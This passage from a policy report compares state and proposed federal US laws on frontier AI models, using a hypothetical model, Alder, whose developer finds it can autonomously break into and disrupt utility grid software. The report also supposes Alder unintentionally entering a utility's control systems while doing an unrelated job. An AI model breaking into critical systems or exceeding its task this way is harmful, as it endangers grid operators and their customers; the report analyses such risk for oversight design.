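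Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours. The fine probably deters companies less than the embarrassment of being sued for breaking a published safety promise.

The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share incident reports and employees' reports of concerns with the federal government, the governor, the legislature and other state agencies. They are not required to, and they must first give serious weight to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Private companies are not among the permitted recipients, so Millbrook Electric, the invented utility, could not get a report this way.

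The statute leaves important details open, such as how specific a "summary" must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 than the one that became law. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with the wording of California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The final law, which the state amended in March 2026, mostly follows California's but has a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat offenders.

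| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who has the full set of duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
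| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's choice of the Department of Financial Services to receive incident reports could be useful, because the department already supervises banks and insurers, which are among the operators at risk. Its staff could ask those banks whether they use the model involved.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither California nor New York can use its law to stop a release because test results look alarming.

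### Attempts to override the state laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so a lasting override would have to come from Congress or the courts.

The most serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override. Trahan wrote that the announcement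 of Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support the bill, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research group. LawAI itself thought the draft would do more harm than good because its override was too broad. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Later proposals narrowed the override of state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states only from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. But by December 4, none of the three leading proposals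 would have overridden stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

### The proposals before Congress

All three leading proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who reviews a model and how hard it is to release one.

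Obernolte and Trahan introduced the **FRONTIER Act**, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It grew out of one part of the Great American AI Act draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The July version would require safety frameworks and reports on new models and incidents. Government-licensed private auditors would check developers' work. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that a developer was using only internally.

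The bill covers companies based partly on their research spending. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents this as a way to spare small companies. The spending test also avoids some of the problems with limits on the number of operations used in training, since a company with a huge research budget can't avoid coverage by training each model just under a limit. A small company that cheaply copied a large model's abilities might still not be covered.

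Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would leave stronger state laws in place, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would have to make disclosures and submit to checks without knowing in advance which results would count as too dangerous.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the **MONITOR Act** on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that in effect formalizes the Trump administration's existing voluntary review. A company seeking approval would presumably have to show the regulator its test results, because the regulator would need evidence to make a decision.

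Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could watch tests instead of waiting for a report. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The sponsors promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

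Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If President Trump signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If downloadable models keep catching up at their recent pace, a model like Alder could be free to download long before an evaluator arrived at the office of Alder's developer.

The Great American AI Act draft is no longer the main proposal for regulating frontier models, but it shows some choices its successors had to make. It would have written the Commerce Department's testing center into law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is ten times the center's current budget. Developers would have reported critical safety incidents to the center, and auditors licensed by the center would have looked for hazards. A developer could have faced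 a $1 million penalty for failing to report a hazard its auditor found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a different bill with a similar name, would also set up the center by statute. The center's work on standards and incident tracking would be voluntary, so Alder's developer could ignore it.

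None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

### One dangerous finding under four sets of rules

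Suppose Alder's developer tests the model on March 1 on a copy of the software that Millbrook and many other utilities use to balance electricity supply and demand. Alder breaks in and disrupts the software in 9 of 20 attempts, with no human help. The developer plans to release Alder to the public on June 1.

Under SB 53, the finding would not trigger the 15-day reporting deadline, because it is a test result and nobody has been hurt. The developer first has to decide whether it describes a catastrophic risk. A blackout confined to Millbrook's half a million customers would qualify only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused $1 billion in property damage, an average of $2,000 per customer. An attack on several utilities at once, in a cold winter, could more easily pass either threshold, so a cautious developer would probably treat the finding as a catastrophic risk.

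The developer would then have to publish a summary of the assessment by June 1. It could black out details to protect cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it described the kind of information removed and explained why. The Office of Emergency Services might learn of the finding earlier if the developer was already using Alder internally and had assessed the danger of doing so. Otherwise, California might not learn of it until the summary was published, when anyone, including criminals, could read it.

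The developer's own framework might be the best protection. If the developer promises in it not to release a model that can disrupt a power grid until certain safeguards are ready, breaking that promise violates SB 53. But the developer can change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could release Alder before explaining the change.

The table shows how the result would differ if each federal proposal were already in operation. The FRONTIER row assumes that the revised bill keeps the July version's audits and emergency orders.

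| Rules | When officials would probably learn of the finding | Who could stop the June 1 release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | By June 1, from a public summary | Only the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | At release, or earlier if an auditor or the developer reports it | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | When the developer applies for approval | The regulator, by withholding approval |
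| SAFE AI Act | Around March 1, if evaluators are following the test | The government, if it considers the model dangerous enough |

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act put the burden on different people. Under FRONTIER, the model Alder would be released on June 1 unless an official intervened, and that official would have many models to oversee and might have only an auditor's summary of this one. Under MONITOR, Alder could not be released until an official was satisfied. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore let too many models through under FRONTIER and hold too many back under MONITOR.

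The SAFE AI Act would get officials the information fastest, but its emergency power might not fit this case well, because an unreleased model on a guarded server is a serious danger but arguably not yet an immediate one. The Act's liability rule also has a gap. Millbrook might be able to recover its losses from the developer if Alder unintentionally got into its control systems while doing a harmless job for someone else, but the rule might not help if a criminal told Alder to attack, because the criminal, at least, intended the action.

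Under the three federal proposals, Millbrook could still be the last to hear about AI risks. All three put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which had no set process for sharing the results of its 2024 survey. The new regulator could have the same problem unless it is explicitly required to share what it learns. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors list critical infrastructure among the things AI threatens, but their announcement does not mention warning its operators.

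The developer could report the flaws to the software's maker on March 1 regardless of the rules, and this would probably help Millbrook more than any of the disclosures above.

### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Supporters of a federal law begin by pointing out that companies can refuse voluntary measures. Schiff wants independent monitors inside AI companies and argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that only legislation can require them at all of them. The Congressional Research Service has told Congress that it could either keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release.

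The leading American developers already take part in voluntary review, but a company may become less willing when it has bad results to hide, which is when its results matter most. American disclosure laws would have little power over a Chinese company that gives its model away. They can at least provide an early warning, because American models usually reach new capabilities first.

Industry, which objected to the Great American AI Act's audits and data-sharing requirements, complains mainly about cost and delay. The cost of writing reports is a weak objection from companies that spend billions of dollars on research. Delay is a stronger objection because a model that can break grid software can also help defenders find the flaws, and they go without that help while a regulator holds the model back. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview suggests that regulators could let vetted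 defenders use a model while deciding whether to allow public release. A licensing law would need to permit this explicitly, or defenders would have to wait for that decision too.

It is harder to decide what should happen to the results after a developer hands them over. The Great American AI Act draft would have let state attorneys general sign up to receive all the non-public information from the reports and audits it required. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defends this by arguing that the federal government would then not be "a single point of failure" in enforcing the law.

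It would, however, create many more places for a leak. If each office that holds the file on Alder has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among 50 offices is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. An attorney general needs to know whether the developer ran its tests and reported them honestly, but not how Alder disrupted the software. A law could give enforcers only the information they need and restrict the method to the few people who have to fix something.

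Expertise may decide whether any of these laws works. The LessWrong analysis criticizes the FRONTIER Act for doing little to establish the office that would carry it out. Trahan's office argued in June for relying on private auditors because they are more agile than a federal regulator. Private auditors probably are more agile, and they may find it easier to pay for good testers. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, partly because of its auditing provisions (Capitol Releases).

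But the government still has to decide which auditors to license and notice when one becomes too friendly with its clients, which takes much of the same expertise. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, told Senate leaders in September that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that the government should set the safety standards. Without a standard, an auditor could report that Alder disrupted the software in 9 of 20 attempts but couldn't determine whether that rate is too high.

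The White House's Super Intelligence Force has not waited for Congress to act and has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A later administration could drop that demand much more easily than it could repeal a statute.

Companies and civil liberties groups might worry most about political use. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, so a power to suspend models could be used to punish a company the president dislikes. The June directive against Anthropic makes this concern more than hypothetical. The MONITOR Act's approval power would be the most tempting to abuse, because an official could block a model just by failing to act.

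Yet officials restricted Anthropic's models even though none of these bills had become law. A statute could require written reasons, a deadline and quick review by a court. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process". If Congress writes those limits carefully, a law that expands the government's formal power over models could still leave it less room for arbitrary decisions than it has now.

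Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting such powers, since one has been used against it, though the limits may still be wise. A useful test for any of these bills is whether an official with good evidence about Alder could stop its release by June 1, and whether an official with no evidence would lose in court.

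Employees are another check on companies and officials. SB 53 protects certain workers who report catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the July version of the FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. If Alder's developer left the March test out of its report, the testers who ran it might be the only people able to disclose it.
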